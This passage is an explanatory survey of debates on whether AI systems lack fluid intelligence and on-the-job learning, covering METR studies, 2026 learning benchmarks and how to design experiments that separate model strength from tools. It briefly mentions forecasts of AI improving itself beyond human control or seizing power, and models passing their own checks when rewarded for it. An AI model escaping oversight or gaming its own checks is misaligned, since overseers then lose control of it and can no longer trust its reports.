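Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that the models are already fairly smart, but the LessWrong discussion began with the opposite assumption. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that current language models aren't yet very smart and compensate with broad knowledge and rules of thumb that each mostly work within one field. In Cattell's terms, they have high crystallised and lower fluid intelligence.

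In people, fluid ability and knowledge usually go together. Cattell thought that a person's knowledge this year depends on their fluid ability last year and their interest in schoolwork. Because everyone has limited time to study, somebody who knows a lot is probably quick to learn. A model can train on far more text than anyone could read, so its knowledge reveals less about its fluid intelligence. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* uses the SAT, the American college admission test, as an example. Two years before the post, its author thought that human-level performance on the test would mean AGI, but models came to do very well on it while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. The post rejects the idea that models are mere parrots, and treats fluid and crystallised intelligence as a continuum.

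Eli agreed that the models, including the then-recent Claude 4.6, had weak fluid intelligence, but thought this might not matter much. In his view, people spend nearly all their working time on routine mental operations, and even those who do reason afresh could often do as well or better with a huge memory of similar cases. For example, a manager may have to work out why two receipts conflict, while an agent that has practised on ten thousand such conflicts could recognise this one as a refund without much reasoning.

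He reached this view partly by watching AI do things he had expected to need general intelligence. When models learned to program well, he concluded that programming needed less general intelligence than he had thought, and that tasks in general probably did too. TsviBT accepted the conclusion about programming but not the one about tasks in general. He argued that if programming needs surprisingly little general intelligence, that might show how programming differs from other tasks.

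TsviBT explained the difference with what he called a cartoon model, in which people gain most of their skills by using general intelligence and by copying others. Language models copy human performances from their training data without necessarily acquiring the general intelligence that first produced them. They also gain skills through reinforcement learning, but these are narrower. Someone who sees a person solve a difficult problem can infer general intelligence, but the same inference may be wrong when a language model solves it. Eli largely accepted this account, though he thought reinforcement learning contributed more and copying less.

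They disagreed more about which tasks matter. TsviBT thought the most important were understanding a new field and inventing concepts that other people then use in science or industry. He thought models were still far worse than people at these tasks, and that giving them more existing concepts would not fix this. A few hours a week of such thinking could affect science more than all the routine work around it, so Eli's estimate of how people spend their time does not settle which tasks matter most.

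AI has since made some mathematical discoveries. In 2026, a model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. The model could not have copied that result from its training data, so it counts against the claim that models only repeat what people have already found. It is weaker evidence against TsviBT's narrower claim, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, and finding one might not require a new concept that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

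### Three ways Eli could be right

Eli summed up his argument as three possibilities. When TsviBT restated them and asked how likely each was, he gave rough guesses.

| Possibility | Eli's guess |
|---|---|
| AI can outdo people at gaining power without much fluid intelligence, by combining many specialised skills | 80% |
| Language-model agents will soon develop fluid intelligence through ordinary further research | 40% |
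| One or two big ideas are missing, and agents that automate engineering will help researchers find them soon | 30% |

The last two can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 70%. The first could be true alongside either of them, so the probability that at least one of the three is true is between 80% and 100%. If the first is independent of the others, that probability is 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94%.

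If machines had already automated almost all routine work and many of the best scientists had turned to AI, Eli thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human control within the following ten years. TsviBT gave AGI about a 5% chance of arriving in the next five or ten years.

The 94% depends on treating the first possibility as independent, and TsviBT suspected that all three shared an assumption. Eli's main evidence for each is how much language models can already do. If they do it largely by copying human performances, all three become less likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the evidence is misleading in this way, and that the combined probability of the three possibilities is 20% if it is and 95% if it isn't. The total then falls to 65%. These numbers are illustrative, but listing several ways a conclusion could be true adds little if the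 same mistake could undermine them all.

The three possibilities also support different conclusions. If the first is true, AI could replace most workers, or seize power, without making fundamental discoveries. TsviBT's point about science doesn't refute that, because he would also have to show that gaining power requires the kind of thinking that models lack. But the first possibility doesn't help predict when anyone will build such a system, and it is no reason to expect AI with human-like fluid intelligence. Eli himself described a version of this future in which a few human geniuses still supply the critical insights.

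He would be surprised if that lasted long. He pointed out that progress in deep learning has seldom depended on ideas like Einstein's. Researchers try obvious things and scale up what works, a method they jokingly call "grad-student descent". AI agents could do this faster and in much larger numbers. TsviBT replied that these obvious ideas may have worked so well because they extracted abilities already present in human writing. If so, their success is weak evidence that more obvious ideas could produce the intelligence behind that writing. He added that compilers and the internet also freed researchers from routine work without soon leading to AGI. Eli answered that far less remains to be discovered now, but that was part of their disagreement.

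TsviBT also appealed to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If machines cannot help with a fraction f of the work, the whole can go at most 1/f times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. The limit is a doubling, roughly the most that TsviBT expected, if half of AI research needs human insight, and a factor of twenty if only a twentieth does. Eli thinks the fraction is small, since even geniuses spend most of their time on routine tasks, and automating these would free them for the rest. TsviBT doubts that researchers can turn the saved hours into insight so easily, since someone who now has one good idea a month may not have ten because an agent runs the experiments.

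Eli's argument gives good reason to take seriously the idea that AI with weak fluid intelligence could automate most routine work. It gives much less support to his confidence that fluid intelligence would soon follow. That depends on how many ideas are missing, and he said he could not easily tell whether one key idea is missing or only engineering.

### Who invented the knowledge and tools

Somebody had to invent everything that Hanson, Henrich and the others regard as decisive. Yudkowsky raised this objection, arguing that intelligence produced speech and writing. If intelligence created the knowledge, it may seem odd to say that knowledge matters more.

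Henrich replies that no inventor needed to understand manioc. Cooks varied the procedure a little, often by accident, and people copied the households that seemed to do well. Over many generations, this could produce a better method than any of them could have designed. Hanson's point about small gains extends this explanation to modern technology. The explanation fits general relativity less well, because one person reached that theory through years of deliberate reasoning. Even so, Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently within a few years of each other, which suggests that earlier mathematics had brought it within reach of a sufficiently able person.

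Both replies still leave a need for capacity, because learners must be able to copy a long procedure accurately and teach it to others, and chimpanzees have built up no comparable body of knowledge. But the objection concerns where knowledge came from, and an AI system does not have to repeat that history. A firm's accountants can prepare its accounts even if none of them could have invented double-entry bookkeeping, and an AI agent that learned bookkeeping in training can do the same. The objection therefore has little force for work with established methods.

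The argument has more force when nobody has yet found a method. An AI that could not invent one by reasoning would have to find it by trial and error, as Henrich's cooks did. Thousands of agents can try variations on a computer program in an afternoon because each test takes seconds. They would not have this advantage when testing manioc recipes, because the harm from a bad recipe may take years to appear.

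## The view that learning from experience decides

People also learn how a particular job works by trial and error. A manager's first tax return for a firm may be poor, but she learns from what the accountant sends back, and her third is good. Patel thinks this kind of improvement explains most of the difference between people and current AI systems. He thinks a system's knowledge and reasoning ability on its first day matter less than whether it has improved after six months.

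### Patel's argument

By June 2025, Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. They tidied automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped him draft essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it, because the person would learn what he liked. His editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience enjoys. A model's abilities stayed as they were at release, and rewriting its instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in employees.

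Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens to the sound and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. He thinks no child would learn this way, yet it is the only way users can teach a model.

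Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the comparison in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes and look up millions more, and that the teacher can repeatedly send back the same student in the same state of mind. He suggests simple fixes for some of Patel's complaints, such as showing the model passages that Patel has already rewritten. He also thinks Patel underestimates how much it takes to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and in many jobs a new employee brings in no net profit for years.

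Mowshowitz's fixes work best when someone can state the lesson or collect examples of it, and when doing so is worth the effort. Patel's follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concerns skills too specific to one workplace for that. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to classify such images. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that nobody would profit from building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. Workers do a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks change from one day to the next, but a person can learn each one from a few remarks.

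He also sees a contradiction in how AI companies behave. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. These are not the only possibilities, as he partly admits. Teaching a model to use a browser once, for all its copies, is cheaper than having each customer's copy learn separately. A company might also use specialised practice to build an automated AI researcher that then invents a better way of learning. Patel finds this very implausible, because the researcher would lack learning abilities that children have, and people have worked on the problem for most of a century.

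Patel also rejects the idea, which Narayanan and Kapoor share, that AI spreads slowly because organisations take time to change. He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants integrate into a new economy almost immediately. Patel argues that if models were really like human workers, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because a firm that has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. The comparison with immigrants doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because immigrants can also sign contracts and take responsibility for mistakes. But it does show that firms can absorb new workers quickly when those workers can learn for themselves how the firm operates.

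Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers were still improving it five years later. He imagines future AI agents pooling what they learn from different jobs. Each agent would combine the knowledge for its own job with what Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls a "cognitive core".

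*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats fast learning as a requirement for general intelligence. Its main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post generously assumes that a professional player has spent two-thirds of the time from birth to age 35 on the game, or about 23 years. On those figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

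The ratio exaggerates the human advantage, because a person comes to StarCraft with years of experience seeing, planning and playing other games. In Chollet's terms, the person starts with much larger priors. AlphaStar also wasn't a language model capable of in-context learning.

These objections don't refute a second point in the post, that a fixed skill loses value wherever opponents, customers or rules change. AlphaStar's win rate eventually levelled off, and some leading players suspected that this was because the few people at its level played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. AlphaStar couldn't adapt to them.

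### The disagreement in 2023

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil had already argued about this in the dialogue that Habryka hosted, where their median forecasts for the automation of remote work ranged from 4 years to 40. Cotra thought that models' in-context learning was far below the human level and wasn't on course to reach it. In a typical demonstration, a user showed GPT-3 a few English sentences with French translations, and the model then translated the next one. It had already learned both languages, so it learned only which task to do from the examples. GPT-4 did better and could pick up the rules of a party game, but Cotra still saw nothing in the models like the human ability to run a company with a brain that evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah.

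She didn't think AI needed this ability to transform the economy. She compared the specialised AI engineer she expected to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon with inherited instincts. The AI would get its coding instincts from training. It would be bad at learning unrelated skills, as the bear would be at learning to hunt antelope, but its job wouldn't require them. It could partly make up for this weakness by reasoning aloud about the lessons of each attempt and saving them in an external memory.

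Kokotajlo also thought bear-like AI was the most plausible outcome, but he expected it to speed up AI research sooner. Erdil gave the lack of transfer as one of his main reasons for doubting that AI would greatly accelerate the economy. He was struck by reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, although a full solution may well have been in its training data.

All three therefore accepted that models learned worse than people and disagreed mainly about how much this mattered. They discussed a test in which developers would train a system on one unfamiliar video game after another, such as platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The developers would then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. Erdil said he would move substantially towards shorter forecasts if the system played decently after about an hour. Strong transfer would also have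 moved Cotra, but Kokotajlo didn't consider it decisive.

### Whether models fail for lack of experience

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo replied to Patel's June essay, and *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reprints parts of what they wrote. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful and said the lack of it might well be what limited the podcast tools. But he thought AI systems failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software engineering, agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad at acting over many steps or were confused. Six months of experience with a project would not explain a lead that appears within three hours.

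In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4's most common failure, in 12 attempts, was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for only 2 of o1's failures. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, often before it had looked at all the relevant code. Nearly all the rest, for both models, involved bad plans, the wrong tools or faulty reasoning.

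These are the failures that Greenblatt describes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the time horizon of the best models, the length of task they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models improved that much even though each kept the same weights after release. However, METR designed its tasks to need little background, which removed most of what an employee learns on the job. The results therefore show that models fail for reasons other than missing experience, but not how often missing experience causes failures in ordinary work.

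Greenblatt's other reply was that people and models may learn in much the same way. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are less reliable at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He guessed that ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast tools, but no company had made this easy for customers. Kokotajlo described a crude way to begin, in which developers train a model further every week, and eventually every day, on data from its work.

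If Greenblatt is right, the obstacle in the macrophage example is cost. Someone can already train a model on one laboratory's slides, but it is unclear when doing so will cost as little as explaining the task to a new employee.

To support his case, he estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, assuming 300 trillion operations a second for thirty years. He expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon.

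10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

One such run would therefore use as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes. Greenblatt thought that if a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners do, using no more computation than the brain, developers would already have enough computing power to make vastly superhuman AI. They hadn't made it, so either their methods learned less from each experience or learning like a person takes more computation than the brain uses. He expected developers to make up for the inefficiency with more practice and data, and to automate AI research before any system could match the best human learners.

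The calculation is fragile because estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously. It also leaves out where a model would get enough useful experience to take advantage of computing power equal to 3,300 lifetimes. Text and practice problems can provide that experience for mathematics or programming. But a model trained on the careers of a thousand accountants still wouldn't have the information that the firm's owner pays for software with a personal card. Greenblatt's arithmetic is a good reason to expect developers can overcome slow learning of general skills, but a weaker reason to expect the same for the local knowledge in Patel's examples.

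### What familiarity with a job is worth

METR has also measured how much people gain from knowing a particular project. Kwa and colleagues gave real repairs from one of METR's own software projects to outside contractors, who were skilled programmers but had never worked on it. On the four repairs the researchers could compare, the project's maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113, about 5 to 18 times as long. The maintainers still wanted changes to the 113-minute repair before they would accept it.

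Four repairs is a very small sample, and part of the difference had nothing to do with knowing the project. Some contractors didn't recognise the tools it used. On METR's other short tasks, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A delay like that makes a newcomer look extremely slow on a five-minute repair but would hardly matter on a month-long project.

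The AI models struggled for a different reason. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. In about 30 attempts, they failed to complete one of the easiest repairs, adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. Overall, the models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelance contractor. If the ratios from those four repairs held more widely, an insider could do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes.

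The maintainers' advantage came from experience, as Patel would expect. An AI might get some of the same advantage by reading the project's old discussions and documents. The comparison measures how much familiarity with a project helps a person, but it doesn't test whether an AI agent would have to gain that familiarity through practice.

People learn unwritten standards through practice. In a METR (2026) study, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI systems had written for a standard programming benchmark. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. One reason they could give was poor code quality, which newcomers often learn about when a maintainer sends their work back. But the maintainers were also harsh or inconsistent judges of people's work, approving only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects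 had already accepted.

METR's best-known study tested whether AI helps people who already have this background. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

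One plausible explanation is that these developers already knew what the AI didn't, and spent more time explaining things to it and correcting its work than it saved them. The trial can't confirm this, because it included no newcomers for comparison, and Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might have contributed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both results are compatible with no effect.

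METR considers even these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks the true benefit of AI is probably larger than it measured.

If AI did become more useful to these developers, it did so without learning on the job as an employee would. Better models and harnesses may have made up for some of the missing experience. The developers also had months to learn which tasks to give the AI and how to describe them, so some of the improvement may have come from what they learned.

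### How well AI systems learned in 2026

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, describes lasting learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness keeps between tasks, such as notes and saved procedures, e is the new experience, and U is the method that turns the experience into an update. In most current agents θ stays the same and only s changes. Updating the weights after every job risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new tasks overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers showed in 1989 that this could happen.

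*Reason to Play* (2026) comes closest to the test that Erdil accepted. It counted the steps people and AI systems needed to win each level of a set of games for the first time. The best reasoning models took about as many steps as people did. The study also measured the distance between each system's distribution of times and people's, with zero meaning identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28, while a program with hand-written knowledge of how such games work scored 0.49. Agents that had to adjust their weights to each game needed orders of magnitude more experience.

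This is a striking change from the models that Cotra discussed in 2023, so AlphaStar is a poor guide to how fast current systems learn. The match was closer in some games than in others. Nearly every agent could win a version of *Zelda*, but two other games remained hard for all of them. The result also supports a narrower version of Patel's complaint. Models learn quickly within a session but lose what they learned when it ends, and changes to the weights, which do last, take far more experience. People learn quickly and retain much of what they learn.

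A first win is also weak evidence of how much a player improves with practice. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of its unfamiliar games several times, and compared them with AI agents. The best student scored higher than an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 in two games and lower in two others. After doing worse than in the previous round, students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The agents were also more likely to repeat the same sequence of actions.

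Those human figures come from the three best players of each game, so an average student might not have beaten the agents. Motivation mattered too. In one game where people did worse, some of them tested less in later rounds or stopped altogether, perhaps because testing took so much effort. Agents don't get bored, which could matter as much as learning speed in a long, tedious job.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a clearer human advantage, but with older models. Groups played five games in a row. Human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when they were told the direction of their error, and 0.57 fewer when the feedback was a number. For groups of AI agents told the direction of their error, the change ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds per game to 0.31 more, and no change was clearly different from zero.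 DeepSeek-V3 produced both extremes, depending on whether its instructions told it to reason step by step. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) also describes the gains of recent self-improving agents as "noisier and less durable", although it treats its human data as only an initial reference.

Tests based on office work are newer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that measure learning across a series of tasks, in areas from software repair to forecasting world events. *Continual Learning Exam* is among the largest efforts of this kind. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, like successive assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The agents keep their notes between tasks, but their weights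 don't change.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The benchmark's creators conclude that learning from experience remains a key challenge. But these scores don't show how much the agent learned, because an agent that never improved could score nearly the same. If it had a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached, it would pass about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks. When agents received feedback on a failed attempt and could resubmit it, their scores rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but correcting one piece of work with a reviewer's comments is different from doing the next piece better. The published results for the 17 systems include no human scores for comparison.

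*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) isolates learning better. An agent does the same 100 tasks twice, once in order, able to save and revise its methods, and once with each task on its own. The difference between the two scores measures what the earlier tasks contributed.

*AhaBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison. On a set of puzzles, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 12.57 points higher when it could use its solutions to earlier ones. Other models gained less, and every model still did much worse than when it received hints. In another part of the benchmark, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ran a simulated vending business. It ended the year $495 in profit, but that figure doesn't show how slowly it learned. Its average position over the year was a loss of $10 because it took so long to recover from its early mistakes.

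The most informative result comes from a set of single-step problems. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of new cases when it had seen an explanation of the method with working code, but 6% when it had seen only a question and its answer. The saxophone comparison therefore fails for skills that someone can write down, because the model can learn those from written instructions. The model was bad at working out the method from an example. Patel's editors do this constantly, since nobody explains to them everything his audience likes.

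Agents that write their own notes have the same difficulty. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compared several ways for agents to turn their work into reusable instructions. The instructions kept improving over repeated attempts when the agent got outside feedback, but not when it relied on its own judgement. That fits Greenblatt's view that models are poor at checking their own work. The instructions helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure, and sometimes made performance worse on open-ended tasks.

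An agent doing the tax return would probably follow a note about the owner's personal card if a colleague wrote one. It would be less likely to notice that software expenses were missing, ask about them and write the note itself. Until agents can do that reliably, someone has to find the lessons for them, and each firm must decide whether that takes less time than doing the work.

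## How to test why a task fails

An agent that leaves software expenses off a tax return might get the return right if a colleague told it that the owner paid for software with a personal card. A better model might also get it right without help, by noticing that a firm of programmers had no software bills and asking why. To find out how much each change contributes, a researcher has to test them separately and together. In the basic experiment, the researcher runs a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without a resource such as a tool, written instructions or information about the job, and measures all four success rates.

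Two of the four rates are not enough to show why a score improved. If a company releases a new model with a new harness and its score rises from 20% to 90%, the model or the harness could be responsible for most of the gain, or each might add little without the other.

### Three possible patterns

Suppose a researcher tests two models on the tax returns of 100 small firms. The resource is a folder for each firm with its passwords, last year's return and notes on its habits. The results below are invented.

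| Invented case | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Weaker model with folder | Stronger model with folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 20% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Complements | 20% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Substitutes | 20% | 50% | 80% | 85% |

If the effects are separate, the folder adds 40 points for either model, and the stronger model adds 30 points with or without the folder. If the folder and model strength are complements, the folder still adds 40 points for the stronger model but only 5 for the weaker one, which can't make much use of it. If they are substitutes, the folder adds 60 points for the weaker model and brings it almost level with the stronger one.

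Statisticians call the difference between the folder's two effects the interaction:

interaction = folder's gain for the stronger model − folder's gain for the weaker model

The interaction is 0 for separate effects, 40 − 5 = 35 for complements and 35 − 60 = −25 for substitutes. Sorting the 100 returns by what each requires shows where these numbers could come from.

| What it takes to get the return right | Separate effects | Complements | Substitutes |
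|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, with or without the folder | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The stronger model; the folder makes no difference | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| The folder; the choice of model makes no difference | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Either the stronger model or the folder | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Both the stronger model and the folder | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Nothing tested here is enough | 10 | 10 | 15 |

If the folder and the stronger model never make a result worse, the interaction equals the number of returns that need both to be correct minus the number that either alone would fix. The interaction could therefore be zero when there are equal numbers of both kinds of return. Researchers can check for this by comparing the results for each return as well as the averages.

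When the effects are separate, a researcher can reasonably credit the folder with 40 of the 70 points between the worst and best results, and the stronger model with 30. When they are complements, the credit depends on which change comes first. If the researcher upgrades the model first, the upgrade adds 30 points and the folder then adds 40. If the folder comes first, it adds 5 points and the upgrade then adds 65.

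The same thing happens with the length and width of a rectangle. Doubling both sides of a rectangle that measures 2 metres by 3 increases its area from 6 square metres to 24. Whichever side doubles first adds 6 square metres and the other then adds 12, so nobody can say how much of the area is due to the length. Averaging each one's gain over the two orders would give the stronger model 47.5 points and the folder 22.5, but this is only a convention for sharing credit. An employer can still answer a narrower question, such as what to buy next. One with the weaker model and no folder gains more by upgrading the model than by adding the folder, and after that upgrade the folder adds 40 points.

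Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution treats capacity and accumulated knowledge as complements. But anyone who expects a capable mind to find whatever it lacks should expect them to be substitutes here, so that a strong enough model does nearly as well without the folder as with it. In the invented substitutes case, the stronger model scores only 50% without the folder and 85% with it. That result would support the view that knowledge and tools are the deciding factor, at least for these models and returns.

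Different models or a different folder might change the result. The upgrade would have looked more important if the researcher had compared a model from 2020 with one from 2026, and the folder would have looked less important if it had contained less information. Capacity and information have no common unit, so the experiment compares a particular upgrade with a particular folder.

The resource being tested can also be experience. Before the test, both models could prepare twenty earlier returns and read the accountant's corrections, while fresh copies of each would take the test without that practice. *ContinualSkillBench* makes this kind of comparison for one agent at a time. Comparing a stronger and a weaker model in this way would show whether better models gain more from practice.

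Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data, because the random errors in all four success rates add up. With 100 independent attempts in each condition, the 35-point interaction in the invented complements example would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A true interaction of 10 points could easily go undetected.

### What can mislead

Instructions may contain the answer. If a note gave the agent the total to enter, the test would measure copying. A note saying that the owner buys software with a personal card still leaves the agent to find the charges and decide which are deductible. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing the instructions before they see the test cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the questions behind unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers worded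 the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

A high score with a harness can also partly reflect its designers' intelligence. If the harness divides a tax return into twelve steps and makes the agent compare the receipts with the bank statement after each one, the designers have done the planning, and the score shows less about whether the model can plan. This is less of a problem when the procedure is general. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a blog post on the abilities that AI systems lack, suggests that when a model struggles to find a memorable insight, a harness could ask it for twenty and then have it choose the best. If this worked, the model would have produced and recognised the insight itself. Trying the same harness on an unrelated job is a good way to find out how much of the work its designers did.

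If a model was trained on the test material, the conditions without the resource can be misleading. A model that saw the returns and their answers in training has already learned some of what the folder would provide, so adding the folder may appear to do little. Kirgis and colleagues chose unpublished papers partly because the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up.

Ceiling effects can make two inputs look like substitutes. In the invented substitutes case, the weaker model already scores 80% with the folder, so the stronger one has no room to add its usual 30 points. Comparing odds instead of percentages helps with this problem. The upgrade multiplies the odds of success by 4 without the folder (from 1:4 to 1:1) but by only 1.4 with it, so the upgrade and the folder still look like substitutes. In the invented separate-effects case, the conclusion changes with the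 scale. The upgrade multiplies the odds by 4 without the folder and by 6 with it, which makes the two mild complements. When the conclusion depends on the scale, researchers need harder tasks or should not make much of it.

A model can also fail because researchers didn't draw out its full ability, a problem they call weak elicitation. In a pilot by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use their harness effectively, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.8. A bug in the harness crashed that model's sessions 14 times in one project and 5 times in another, and each restart lost some of its accumulated context. The papers from both projects were poor, so the bug probably didn't determine the result, but it could have on a shorter test. Sometimes researchers can't test the strongest model. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier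 AI research.

Comparisons with people raise similar problems. The agents had six days for each paper, while the original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing power. METR's comparison of newcomers with maintainers shows how much the result depends on which people are chosen. A fair human comparison would give people of known experience the same tools, information and time as the agent, or measure what changes when they get more.

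### Rating what each task demands

The four-way experiment requires a resource that researchers can add and remove, but nobody can remove the knowledge of chemistry from a model's weights without affecting its reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate how much each question demands of different abilities, then look at which demands a model fails to meet. *Nature* published a revised version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

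The ratings use 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

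The last two scales cover other reasons a question may be easy or hard. Atypicality is high when a question is unlikely to have appeared in books or online, so a low rating means the model may have memorised it. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need. Without this scale, a question that bundled ten easy sums together would seem to demand advanced mathematics, because a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A separate measure records how hard an answer is to guess.

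GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. In outline:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

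Here d is the question's demand, a is the model's ability, and k is how sharply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would push that average below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

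The ratings can explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another with the same label. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 61.8% on easier Olympiad problems, 13.3% on harder ones and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. People have used all four as tests of reasoning. But GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier Olympiad problems and more knowledge of natural and applied science, so the model probably failed on these two tests for different reasons, even though its scores were close. If so, a science library should help it more on GPQA than on those Olympiad problems, which a four-way experiment could check.

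Such explanations deserve more trust if the ratings can predict results on questions the AI hasn't yet answered. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings and measured its success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the AI got right had received a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

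| Method of prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

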